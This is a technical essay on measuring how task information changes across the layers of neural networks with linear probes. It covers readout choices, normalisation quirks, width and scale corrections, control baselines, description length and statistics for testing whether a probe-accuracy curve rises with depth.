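RMSNorm(x)_j = g_j · x_j / √((x_1² + … + x_d²) / d)

BERT normalises at the end of every block, so all its entries are comparable in this respect. Llama and Qwen models normalise a copy of the residual stream at the start of each attention and feed-forward step. They normalise the stream itself only once, after the last block and just before the output head. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports, from a check of the Qwen2 and Llama code in version 5.19.0 of the library, that entries 1 to L − 1 are the raw residual stream and entry L comes after the final normalisation.

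The last step of such a curve mixes the effects of a block and a normalisation. RMSNorm divides each vector by a different number, so it isn't an affine map, and it can raise or lower a linear probe's score by itself. The same problem affects differences between entries. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) subtracts each entry from the next to get what each block added, but if the library has normalised entry L, the last difference also includes the effect of the normalisation.

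Hugging Face warns that the last entry of hidden_states may not equal last_hidden_state, a separate output, because some models process the latter further. In *Swin transformer hidden states( feature map) different*, a user compared the two in Swin, an image transformer, and found that they were not equal.

The lengths of the vectors usually show which case applies. If all the weights g were 1, RMSNorm would give every vector of width 4,096 a length of exactly √4096 = 64. The learned weights change that length, but the lengths stay close together. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports last-token vectors with lengths around 140 at the end of Llama-3.1-8B, and between about 300 and 330 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

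An experimenter can treat all layers alike by hooking the last block before the final normalisation or by normalising every layer's output. *interpreting GPT*, the 2020 blog post that introduced the logit lens, normalised every layer's output but left out the normalisation's learned weights. *STONIC* (2026), a protocol for measuring the values that language models express, saves the outputs of every block and of the final normalisation in separate files, so either approach is possible.

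### After attention or after the whole block

Experimenters usually read the residual stream after each complete block. For a finer curve of 2L + 1 points, they can also read it halfway through each block, after the attention output has been added, because the stream there also belongs to the chain of full states. The attention output before the addition is a different quantity, since it leaves out everything already in the stream.

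In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained classifiers to identify a word's dictionary form and grammatical inflection from language models' internal vectors, using either the residual stream or the attention outputs averaged over heads. Accuracy on the dictionary form dropped sharply in the middle layers with the attention outputs and later partly recovered, but it stayed higher with the residual stream. A curve drawn from attention outputs alone would therefore show a dip that mostly reflects the choice of vectors.

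### From many vectors to one

Each layer of a convolutional network returns a grid of numbers per channel. The seventh block of ResNet-50 produces 28 × 28 × 512 = 401,408 numbers per image, and a linear probe for 1,000 categories would need about 400 million weights to use them all. Averaging each channel over its grid, as Alain and Bengio did, leaves 512 numbers but discards where in the image a feature occurred. ResNet-50 itself averages the grids only after its last block, just before the output head, so probing these averages may favour that block.

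For a transformer with T tokens, and x_i(l) the vector at position i after block l, there are three common readouts:

- The special token: r(l) = x_CLS(l). BERT and many image transformers add a token called CLS to every input, to gather information about the whole.
- The last token: r(l) = x_T(l). In a decoder-only model, attention only reaches backwards, so this is the one position that can draw on the entire prompt.
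- The mean: r(l) = (x_1(l) + … + x_T(l)) / T, leaving out padding, the filler tokens that make inputs in a batch equally long.

Klabunde and colleagues used the vector of the token that feeds the final classifier, which is CLS for BERT and the final token for SmolLM2, a decoder-only model. They also tried the mean over tokens. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) used several readouts on 25 language models and found that the best layer depended strongly on the readout. For tasks about single words, Li and Subramani use the vector of the word's last piece when the tokeniser has split it.

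*LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) lists further variants, including a weighted mean over positions and averages over several layers. Averaging over layers may make a good sentence vector, but it is unsuitable for a layer curve because it merges the layers being compared. BERT's pooler_output is also unsuitable as the curve's last point, because it is the CLS vector passed through an extra linear layer, trained to predict whether one sentence follows another, and then a tanh.

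When a model generates text, it produces each token at one step and processes it as input at the next. The final token of an answer therefore has no hidden states unless the model runs for one more step. *STONIC* runs this extra step and discards the resulting token.

### The constant vector at the embedding layer

The CLS token is identical and has the same position in every input. At the embedding layer, no attention has acted, so the token's vector is also identical for every input, and a probe must give every example the same prediction. The probe's best accuracy is the share of the most common label, and the vector has zero bits of usable information about the label.

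Usable information can't be negative, so its true value can't drop below the first point's zero at the next point. It will be higher if attention brings anything relevant to the CLS position, which even a block with random weights can do. The curve's first rise therefore follows from the setup and isn't evidence about the effect of training.

The last token has the same problem if every prompt ends the same way, for example with "Answer:" or the closing marker of a chat format. Averaging over a few final tokens helps only if some of them vary. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* averages the last eight prompt tokens. A long template could fill all eight, but the paper avoids the artefact by dropping the embedding entry. If most prompts end in a full stop and some in a question mark, the score at entry 0 will be close to chance but not exactly at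 it.

The first position is an even worse choice in a decoder-only model because it can attend only to itself. If every input begins with the same start token, the vector at that position is identical across inputs at every layer, so the curve is flat. Batra and colleagues' tables include 24 curves for decoder-only models with a CLS readout on multiple-choice questions. In all 24, a layer in the first third of the network came within 0.01 of the best score. We would expect roughly this result if the CLS readout used the first position, but small models that mostly guess would also produce flat curves.

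Mean pooling has no such artefact, but it starts as a bag of words, a representation that records which words occur and ignores their order. GPT-2 shows why. Its embedding layer adds a word vector e(w_i) and a position vector p_i, so the mean over T tokens is

r(0) = (e(w_1) + … + e(w_T)) / T + (p_1 + … + p_T) / T.

Swapping two words leaves the first term unchanged, and the second depends only on the length, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same vector. BERT normalises each sum before averaging, so a faint trace of word order can survive. Entry 0 is still a useful baseline. A probe for a text's topic may already do well there, while a probe for who bit whom starts at chance, and a rise in its accuracy at later layers means that the network has combined words with their positions.

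When every input ends in the same token, the first block's attention output at that token is a weighted sum of vectors computed from the individual tokens. Entry 1 is then not much more than a weighted bag of words, which is roughly what mean pooling already gives at the embedding layer. The large first step in a last-token curve may therefore mostly reflect averaging that the experimenter could have done directly.

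Curves for pooled image features have a milder form of this problem. Alain and Bengio represented the input image by three numbers, its average red, green and blue values. These averages vary between images, but a linear probe trained on them understates what one could do with all the pixels.

### Which layers belong on one curve

Points belong on the same curve if each state is computed from the one before it, and if the experimenter reads them all in the same way. By that rule, the parts of a network divide as follows:

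| Part of the network | Where to plot it |
|---|---|
| Embedding layer | Entry 0, as a baseline; outside the test if the readout makes it constant |
| Blocks | The curve itself |
| Final normalisation | A separate point, unless every entry gets the same treatment |
| Output head | A reference line |
| Auxiliary branch | Off the curve |
| Encoder and decoder | Two curves |

The output head turns the last representation into one score per label or per word in the vocabulary. It is usually a linear map, so it can't add information that a linear probe could use. If the probe predicts the labels the network was trained on, the head's error is a useful comparison, and Alain and Bengio drew it as a line across their ResNet-50 plot.

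The later layers of the main path don't depend on an auxiliary branch. In Inception v3, Alain and Bengio found that the branch had a slightly lower error than the main output during training, so including it in the curve would have produced a peak followed by a drop.

A long skip connection can also route the useful signal around some layers. Alain and Bengio trained a network of 128 fully connected layers on handwritten digits, with a connection that bypassed the first half. The network learned the task, but the probes showed that no useful signal passed through the bypassed layers. Plotting all 128 layers in one sequence would make it look as if task information disappeared and then returned.

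In encoder–decoder models, one stack of blocks processes the input and a second generates the output. Hugging Face returns their hidden states as two tuples. The decoder's entry 0 contains only the embeddings of output tokens, so joining the tuples would make the measured task information drop suddenly where the decoder begins. The decoder's first token is normally a fixed start symbol, so its embedding is again the same for every input.

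### Saving the representations

Training a probe takes many passes over the same examples, and the network's outputs don't change between passes. Alain and Bengio therefore suggest running the network once and saving its outputs. With ResNet-50, they could run about 100 images a second through the network, or load saved outputs for 6,000 images a second from the local disk. At those rates, a pass over the roughly 1.28 million training images in ImageNet takes three and a half minutes from disk instead of three and a half hours through the network. Saved outputs can be reused only if the inputs stay the same, so random cropping and other augmentation have to be off.

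Disk space depends mainly on whether the experimenter saves a vector for every token. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) keeps 96 token vectors from each of 32 layers. At 4,096 numbers per vector and two bytes per number, that takes 25 MB per example, or about 250 GB for 10,000 examples. Saving one vector for each of the 33 entries would take 0.27 MB per example, or 2.7 GB in total. *STONIC* keeps three single-token vectors and one average over the answer from each layer. It computes the average while the model runs, so memory use doesn't grow with the length of the answer, but trying another readout later means running the model again.

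### A procedure, and checks for it

1. Load a fixed version of the model and the library, switch to evaluation mode so that dropout is off, and turn off gradients.
2. Choose one reading point, normally the residual stream after each block, and add the embedding as entry 0.
3. Choose one readout and use it at every layer.
4. Run all inputs in a fixed order and save one matrix per layer, with the example identifiers, labels and padding masks.
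5. Fit the probes from the saved matrices.

Most errors in these steps produce a plausible curve and no error message. A few comparisons on a handful of inputs catch them:

- Count the entries. There should be L + 1, and each vector's length should be the width of the model, not the size of its vocabulary.
- Run block k + 1 on entry k, with the same mask and position settings, and compare the result with entry k + 1. A mismatch at every step means the numbering is off. A mismatch only at the last step usually means the library has normalised entry L.
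- Apply the output head to the last state, after exactly one final normalisation if the model has one. The result should equal the model's own output scores.
- Compute the variance of each layer's vectors across inputs. If it is zero at entry 0, begin the monotonicity test at entry 1.
- Run one short input alone and again in a batch with longer ones. The two vectors should agree up to rounding. If they don't, the readout has probably picked up padding, which is easy to do with the last token because Hugging Face recommends padding BERT's inputs on the right, while many scripts for decoder-only models pad on the left.

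## Comparing layers that differ in width, scale and baseline

The activation matrices saved from two layers can differ in their number of columns and the size of their entries. Either difference can change a probe's score even if the layers are equally useful for the task. A score also needs a baseline, because a probe may do well from simple cues alone or from features that an untrained network would also produce.

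### How width distorts a curve

ResNet-50's pooled representations widen from 256 features to 2,048, so Alain and Bengio's probes had 256,000 weights at the first blocks and 2,048,000 at the last. Extra features can't hurt a probe trained on unlimited data, because training can set the weights of useless ones to zero, but when data is limited the extra weights can also fit noise.

Linear regression gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose that, with unlimited data, a regression could explain 60% of a target's variance from either of two layers, one with 256 features and one with 2,048. For d Gaussian features and N training examples, the expected held-out error of an ordinary least-squares fit is

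error = noise × (1 + d / (N − d − 1)),

where the noise is the 40% of variance that neither layer can explain. With 10,000 examples, the held-out R² is about 0.59 for the narrow layer and 0.50 for the wide one, so the curve falls although neither layer is better. With 1.28 million examples, the size of ImageNet's training set, the two scores differ by less than 0.001.

In ResNet-50, comparing only blocks of the same width avoids the problem. The network has 12 steps between neighbouring blocks of equal width, and the error falls at every one. Together, these steps account for 0.53 of the total drop of 0.63 between the first block and the last, so the rising trend in this network is not a product of width.

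Inception v3 was harder to correct. Alain and Bengio concluded there was "no simple 'fair' solution" to the problem that 1,000 random features are a much larger share of some layers than of others. Still, 13 of the 17 probes were at points with more than 100,000 features, so most of the curve comes from layers that lost a similar share of their features.

### Remedies for unequal width

| Remedy | What it assumes |
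|---|---|
| Keep k random features | The label information is spread over many features, to a similar degree in every layer |
| Keep the top k principal components | The label depends on the directions in which the vectors vary most |
| Project onto k random directions | The classes are far enough apart to survive some distortion |
| Tune a ridge penalty for each layer | The validation set is large enough to pick a good penalty |
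| Repeat the probe at several sample sizes | The largest sample is close to where the scores level off |

Principal component analysis (PCA) does not use the labels, so it will discard a direction that determines the label if the vectors vary little along it. This could happen in one layer and not in the next. Garg reduced the representations of scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, to 64 components before probing them. Garg fitted the PCA on training rows only, which keeps the held-out examples from influencing the choice of directions.

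Random projection multiplies every vector by a fixed matrix of random numbers. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the number of dimensions needed to roughly preserve the distances between N points grows with the logarithm of N and doesn't depend on the original width. A layer with 4,000 features and one with 426,320 can therefore be projected to the same number of dimensions, k. Alain and Bengio considered learning the projection, but warned that its matrix could take more storage than the probe. A random matrix doesn't have to be stored, because the experimenter can regenerate it from a seed.

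Ridge regression keeps all the features and penalises large weights. If X is the matrix of representations, with each column centred on zero, and Y codes the labels as columns of zeros and ones, the fitted weights are

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The number of features the probe can effectively use is

df(λ) = Σ_j μ_j / (μ_j + λ),

where the μ_j are the eigenvalues of XᵀX. A direction with a lot of variance adds almost one to this sum, and a direction with very little adds almost nothing.

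Two layers of equal width can thus have very different effective widths, which matters for transformers. In *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026) measured how many dimensions contribute at each layer of CLIP, an image and text model, on photographs of cars, and found that the number peaked in the middle layers. They argue that ridge regression gives stable scores that are comparable across layers. The scores are stable, but they are comparable only if λ suits each layer, because the same λ leaves a different effective width at each one.

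Tuning λ for every layer and repeating the whole measurement at several sample sizes is probably the best default, because it assumes the least about where in the vector the label information lies. If the ranking of two layers changes as the sample grows, the difference between them partly reflects how quickly a probe can learn from each.

### Scale and dominating dimensions

In many transformers, the residual stream grows with depth. In GPT-2 XL, the vectors get about 4.5% longer at each block, which compounds to roughly eightfold over 48 blocks. This has little effect on the network, since each block normalises its input, but it weakens the penalty on a probe trained with L2 regularisation. Multiplying all the features by c has the same effect as dividing the penalty weight λ by c², so a fixed penalty is about 64 times weaker at the end of GPT-2 XL than at the start.

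When a probe's weights are penalized, an increase in feature scale alone can produce a rising curve. Suppose a single feature could explain 60% of a target's variance without the penalty, and the penalty halves its weight at an early layer. The R² there is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5²) = 0.45. If the feature is eight times larger at the last layer and nothing else has changed, the penalty reduces the weight by only 1.5%, and the R² is 0.60. Training a probe by gradient descent for a fixed number of steps can have a similar effect, because weights on small features take longer to grow.

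The growth is also uneven across coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate measures of similarity between vectors in transformer language models. These dimensions respond mainly to full stops and the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average cosine similarity between two tokens in the first position was above 0.99. For tokens in other positions, it was 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa.

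Later work calls the most extreme values massive activations. According to *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025), they are 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the typical values in a layer and can stay nearly constant across inputs. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that they arise at one layer and residual connections carry them to later layers. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced their onset to a single coordinate in the input to one feed-forward network. The scale of the representations can therefore change abruptly at one depth, and a kink in the layer curve there may have nothing to do with the task.

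Mean pooling can turn a massive activation into a signal about text length. If one coordinate is always 1,000 at the first position and close to zero elsewhere, its mean over T tokens is about 1,000/T, which is 50 for a text of 20 tokens and 20 for a text of 50. A probe could then do better than chance on any task whose label correlates with length, starting at the layer where the activation first appears. Leaving the first position out of the mean avoids this.

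The usual correction for scale is to standardise each coordinate, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training rows:

z_j = (x_j − mean_j) / sd_j

Standardising each coordinate doesn't improve an unpenalised linear probe trained to convergence, because the probe could have rescaled its own weights. Under a fixed penalty, standardising removes the overall growth in activation scale with depth, but it also gives equal weights equal influence on the prediction, even on coordinates that contain mostly noise.

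Standardising can also hide information. For example, a coordinate might be near 1,000 for 1% of examples and near zero for the rest, where it varies with a standard deviation of 1. Its overall standard deviation is about 100, so standardising shrinks the variation in the other 99% of examples to about 0.01, and a penalised probe will barely use it. One check is to redraw the curve after dividing each centred layer by a single number, such as the average length of its vectors, instead of standardising each coordinate. If the curve's shape changes, it depends on the scaling.

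### Untrained networks and random labels

An untrained network shows how much of a rise comes from the architecture. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) ran ELMo's trained word vectors through a recurrent network with random weights. A linear probe on the output identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy. The same probe reached 97.2% on ELMo's first layer above the word vectors and 96.6% on its second, so by accuracy alone the second layer looks barely better than the random network.

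Their control task, which gives each word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, tests how much of this accuracy could come from memorising words. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Representation | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network on word vectors | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
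| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

From layer 1 to layer 2, part-of-speech accuracy falls by 0.6 points while selectivity rises by 5.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, and that probes there use it to guess the part of speech. If so, the small drop in accuracy doesn't show that layer 2 represents parts of speech less well.

Selectivity is a poor replacement for accuracy on a layer curve, however. It rises here only because control accuracy falls faster than task accuracy, so a layer can gain selectivity by making words harder to identify. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy also dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one, so control accuracy reflects the representation as well as the probe's capacity to memorise. Pimentel and colleagues add that the control task is unlike language because it always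 gives a word the same tag, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb.

Random labels also give no information about other simple cues. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained probes to identify a word's neighbours from its own vector in BERT. Accuracy was between 6% and 12% at layer 0. It peaked at 62.3% in layer 3 for the next word, and at 51.2% in layer 2 for the previous word. For words two steps away, it peaked at 24.2% in layer 6. The word itself became harder to identify at every layer up to layer 11.

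A probe for grammar could therefore improve over the first few layers just because the neighbouring words have become easier to read. Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that none of the usual baselines rules this out. An untrained network comes closest, since it also mixes in context, but a trained network may preserve the neighbouring words better without representing any grammar.

A control is more useful when it targets a specific cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state leads to success on a question. Success rates differ by position, so a probe could score well just by identifying a state's position. The control shuffles the labels among the states at each position, separately for every task and layer. This preserves each position's success rate but makes the individual outcomes random. Each control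 probe reuses the penalty chosen for the real probe. All 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on beat their controls, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

### Description length

Two layers can reach the same accuracy even if one needs a far larger probe or far more data to get there. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a score that includes this effort. In its setup, a sender has the representations and their labels, and a receiver has only the representations. The score is the number of bits the sender must transmit for the receiver to recover all the labels. If the sender uses a probe to compress the labels, the receiver needs that probe too, so the score also includes the bits needed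 to transmit it.

The online code pays for the probe indirectly. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without compression, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both sides train a probe on those labels, and the sender uses it to compress the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1)

Here p_i is the probability from the probe trained on all the labels up to the end of block i. Voita and Titov ended their blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100% of the data. L adds up the probe's losses along its learning curve, so it combines comparisons at different sample sizes into one number.

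The variational code pays for the probe directly. It replaces each weight with a probability distribution and charges for how far the distributions β move from a prior α that both sides know:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − average over β of Σ log₂ p(label | representation)

*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) notes that this is only an upper bound on the description length. A layer could look worse just because the bound is looser for that layer.

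Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbit | 302 kbit |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbit | 515 kbit |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbit | 717 kbit |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the description length for random tags is almost twice as many bits. Description length also separates layers 1 and 2 more clearly. Accuracy was 97.48% on layer 1 and 97.31% on layer 2 with one random seed, but 97.38% and 97.48% with another, so the order reversed. The order by description length was the same for all five seeds.

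They also tested seven language tasks on a version of ELMo with random weights above the word vectors. The random network's two layers had nearly identical description lengths on every task, so depth alone brought almost no improvement after layer 1. The share of the improvement over layer 0 that required training varied by task. For labelling grammatical dependencies, the online code fell from 175 kilobits at layer 0 to 106 in the random network and 74 in the trained one, so the random network gave about two thirds of the trained network's improvement. For labelling phrases, the figures were 1,149, 1,081 and 570, and the random network gave only about an eighth.

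Whether a layer looks better or worse than the one before it can depend on the score. When the task was to classify the relation between two phrases, accuracy rose from 75.2% on layer 1 to 77.0% on layer 2. The variational code got longer, from 8.0 to 8.4 kilobits, and the online code got shorter, from 8.8 to 8.6. Layer 2 was worse than layer 1 on all seven tasks by the variational code, but on only five by the online code. Description length also depends on the size of the dataset. As the dataset grows, the bits needed to learn the probe become a smaller share of the total, and the online code per label approaches the ordinary cross-entropy. A paper that reports description lengths should state how many examples it used.

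### What a layer adds to an earlier one

Probing papers often subtract the score of a baseline B, such as the embedding layer, from the score of each layer's representation R_l. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, call the result baselined probing performance:

baselined gain = score(R_l) − score(B)

For a layer curve, this subtracts the same number at every depth and leaves the shape unchanged. It also penalises a layer for losing what B already had. A layer that represented only the parts of speech one can't guess from the word alone would score below the word vectors, since most words are unambiguous. Hewitt and colleagues therefore propose giving the probe both vectors at once:

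conditional gain = score([B; R_l]) − score([B; 0])

The square brackets denote concatenation, and 0 is a vector of zeros that fills the second slot. If the score is the negative cross-entropy, the conditional gain estimates how much usable information R_l adds to B.

They measured both gains for ELMo with linear probes, using the word vectors as B:

| Task | Baselined gain, layers 1 and 2 | Conditional gain, layers 1 and 2 |
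|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20, 0.16 bits | 0.22, 0.20 bits |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99, 0.81 bits | 1.00, 0.87 bits |
| Named entities | 0.24, 0.23 bits | 0.25, 0.24 bits |
| Sentiment | 0.18, 0.13 bits | 0.17, 0.13 bits |

For parts of speech, conditioning on the word halves the drop from layer 1 to layer 2, from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. Hewitt and Liang were partly right that easier access to word identity explains layer 1's advantage, but layer 1 keeps a small advantage even after conditioning. In RoBERTa, the ordinary curve for parts of speech declines in the later layers. The conditional curve stays high until much deeper in the network, so the decline is mostly a loss of information that the embedding layer already provided. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning does not change the trend.

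Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, replaced the fixed baseline with the previous layer, which gives two local measures:

local baselined gain = score(R_l) − score(R_{l−1})

local conditional gain = score([R_l; R_{l−1}]) − score(R_{l−1})

The local baselined gain is just the step in the layer curve, so the curve is monotone exactly when this gain is never negative. The local conditional gain can be positive even where the curve falls. Suppose the label consists of three independent coin flips, a, b and c, giving eight equally common classes. A linear probe can read a and b from one layer, but only c from the next:

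| Input to the probe | Usable information |
|---|---|
| Earlier layer | 2 bits |
| Later layer | 1 bit |
| Both layers together | 3 bits |

The curve falls by one bit, even though a new bit, c, became accessible to a linear probe at the later layer. If these are whole layers, the earlier one must already have contained c in a form the probe couldn't decode, for example as the XOR of two coordinates.

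With unlimited data, the local conditional gain can never be negative, because the probe can ignore the new layer. The gain therefore can't test whether a curve is monotone, though it can locate where information becomes accessible. Joining two layers also doubles the width of the probe's input, which brings back the overfitting problem when data is limited. The zeros in Hewitt and colleagues' formula equalise the number of weights, but a weight on a zero does nothing, so they don't equalise the opportunity to fit noise. One could instead replace the zeros with the new layer's vectors shuffled across examples, which have the same width and scale but no connection to the labels.

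Kunz and Kuhlmann applied the measures to seven BERT models, each for a different language, with probes trained on data from 1,000 sentences. One task was to tag words whose part of speech is not the most common one for that word, which requires context. On average, accuracy peaked at layer 6.1, but the largest local conditional gain came at layer 1.3, and the first three layers accounted for 77% of all positive gains. Another task was to locate a word's grandparent in the sentence's grammatical tree. One might expect this information to emerge much later, but the first three layers still accounted for 61% of all positive gains. Accuracy can therefore peak in the middle of a network after one or two large gains followed by many small ones.

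The results varied a lot between models. On the tagging task, layer 1 contributed 55% of the gains in the Finnish model and 3% in the Turkish one. The conditional and baselined versions of the local gain gave similar patterns, so layers in these models seldom discarded much task information while adding something new. Kunz and Kuhlmann point out that their shares count only gains, and that residual connections could make the local measures misleading if information fades and reappears.

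### Floor and ceiling

Subtracting a baseline still doesn't show how much improvement was possible. Garg uses two reference points. The floor is the best R² one can reach from a chosen set of simple inputs, and the ceiling is the best R² one can reach from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

U = (R² of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

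Garg tested this on small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies into one estimate, as a meta-analysis does. Each study reports an effect and its sampling variance. The true effects also differ between studies, by an amount the model must infer from the spread of the results. That amount affects how much weight each study should get. Garg probed for the logarithm of the total weight and used the score from predicting it with the sampling variances alone as the floor.

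He then moved the trained model to data in which sampling noise was a larger part of the variation:

| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The probe recovered about the same share of what was available after the shift as before, although its result fell from 0.64 to 0.40. No method could have exceeded 0.47 on the shifted data, so the drop need not mean that the representation failed. Conditional probing would have been misleading here because the conditional gain from a linear probe fell from 0.58 to 0.31. Nearly all of that fall is explained by the headroom, also estimated with a linear probe, which fell from 0.62 to 0.33.

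For a single task and dataset, none of this can change the order of the layers. If every layer has the same floor and ceiling, the difference between layers l and m is

U_l − U_m = (R²_l − R²_m) / (ceiling − floor),

which has the same sign as the raw difference as long as there is any headroom. A monotone curve stays monotone, and a peak stays at the same layer.

The reference points affect what a rise means. Garg revisited a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. A linear probe identified whether squares were black, white or empty with 74% accuracy. The floor, computed from which player had placed each disc without accounting for flips, was 80%. Accuracy on this task could therefore rise at every layer to 74% and still give no evidence that the network had computed the flips. When the probe instead classified squares as "mine", "theirs" or "empty", from the point of view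 of the player to move, it reached 99% against a floor of 81%.

The reference points also matter when comparing or averaging curves from different tasks. Suppose that from one layer to the next, the score falls from 0.60 to 0.50 on a task with a headroom of 0.8, and rises from 0.50 to 0.55 on a task with a headroom of 0.1. The average raw score falls by 0.025, but the average share of headroom rises by about 0.19, because the changes are −0.125 and +0.5. When the headroom is this small, small errors in the estimated reference points can change the shares substantially. Underestimating the ceiling also inflates the share recovered. For tasks with almost no headroom, it is safer to compare the raw scores with the floor directly, as Garg does for several published probes.

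## Testing whether a layer curve rises

Even when the layers are comparable, "the scores rise with depth" can mean several things. Papers use the word "monotonic" for at least four claims:

- Every step rises, so the curve is strictly monotone.
- The trend rises, so deeper layers tend to score higher than shallower ones.
- The last layer is the best.
- The last layer is within some tolerance of the best, such as one percentage point.

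If every step rises, the other three claims are also true, and a last layer that is best is also within any tolerance of the best. Otherwise, none of the claims implies another, as these five invented curves show:

| Curve | Accuracy by layer (%) | Rising steps | Kendall's τ | Isotonic residual (points) | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 55, 60, 65, 70 | 4 of 4 | 1.0 | 0 | Best |
| B | 50, 60, 58, 66, 70 | 3 of 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Best |
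| C | 50, 58, 66, 74, 70 | 3 of 4 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4 points below the best |
| D | 70, 60, 50, 40, 71 | 1 of 4 | −0.2 | 10.0 | Best |
| E | 70, 71, 70.8, 70.5, 70.2 | 1 of 4 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 points below the best |

Curves B and C have the same upward trend, but of the two, only B scores highest at the last layer. D also scores highest at the last layer, although its scores fall through most of the network. E is nearly flat and has no upward trend, so its last layer scores within one point of its best layer.

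Published curves differ in the same ways. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on all 64 layers of the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to detect which parts of a bibliographic reference the model had invented. The rank correlation between AUROC and depth is similar for author names (+0.60) and titles (+0.55). But the author-name curve dips to 0.892 at layer 8, peaks at 0.935 at layer 46 and then declines, while the title curve reaches its maximum of 0.888 at the last layer.

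The same paper describes the curve for publication years as degrading "monotonically" after the initial layers, from 0.830 at layer 2 to 0.790 at layer 62. The curve's rank correlation with depth is −0.52. If the curve had fallen at every step between those two layers, the correlation would be −0.73 or lower, whatever the values at the other three layers. "Monotonically" must therefore mean a general decline here.

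Averaging can also make a claim sound stronger than it is, because an average can rise at every step even if few of the individual curves do. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025), for example, reports that accuracy "improves monotonically with depth" in the larger of its GPT-2 models, based on averages over ten random train–test splits.

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) tested whether models represent a hidden rule that switches without warning. They write that this representation "increased progressively with depth", but they compared only three blocks, each combining about a third of the layers. Three values in random order would rise at both steps one time in six. The analysis leaves out the embedding and the final layer, so it can't show whether the final layer represents the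 rule best.

### Statistics for one curve

The share of rising steps only compares neighbouring layers. Kendall's τ compares all pairs:

τ = (pairs in order − pairs out of order) / all pairs

Spearman's ρ uses the difference d between each layer's position and the rank of its score. For n layers without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)).

Both range from −1 to 1 and use only the order of the scores, so a drop of 0.1 points can count as much as a drop of 10. This is why D and E have the same τ.

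Isotonic regression accounts for the size of the drops. It finds the never-falling curve closest to the data in squared distance by averaging neighbouring values that are out of order until no value is lower than the one before it. In curve C, it replaces 74 and 70 with 72 and 72. The residual is the root-mean-square distance between the original and fitted curves, in the same units as the scores. It is 10 points for D and 0.3 for E.

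In *Monotonicity in asset returns*, a paper on whether riskier investments earn more, Patton and Timmermann (2010) add up the upward moves and the downward moves separately. These two totals are easy to report for a layer curve and show how much of its movement is downward.

### The ResNet-50 curve, worked through

Alain and Bengio's published curve for ResNet-50 has 17 points, and therefore 16 steps and 17 × 16 / 2 = 136 pairs. Only blocks 7 and 8 are out of order, with errors of 0.76 and 0.77. In terms of accuracy, the results are:

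| Statistic | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rising steps | 15 / 16 | 94% |
| Pairs in order | 135 / 136 | 99.3% |
| Kendall's τ | (135 − 1) / 136 | 0.985 |
| Spearman's ρ | 1 − (6 × 2) / (17 × 288) | 0.998 |
| Isotonic residual | √(2 × 0.005² / 17) | 0.0017 |
| Total upward and downward movement | | 0.69 and 0.01 |
| Lead of the last layer over the next best | 0.39 − 0.31 | 0.08 |

The share of pairs in order is the same kind of quantity as the conformity rate, which researchers use to test layer similarity. By these figures, the upward trend is almost as strong as possible and the last layer is clearly the best, although the curve falls at one step.

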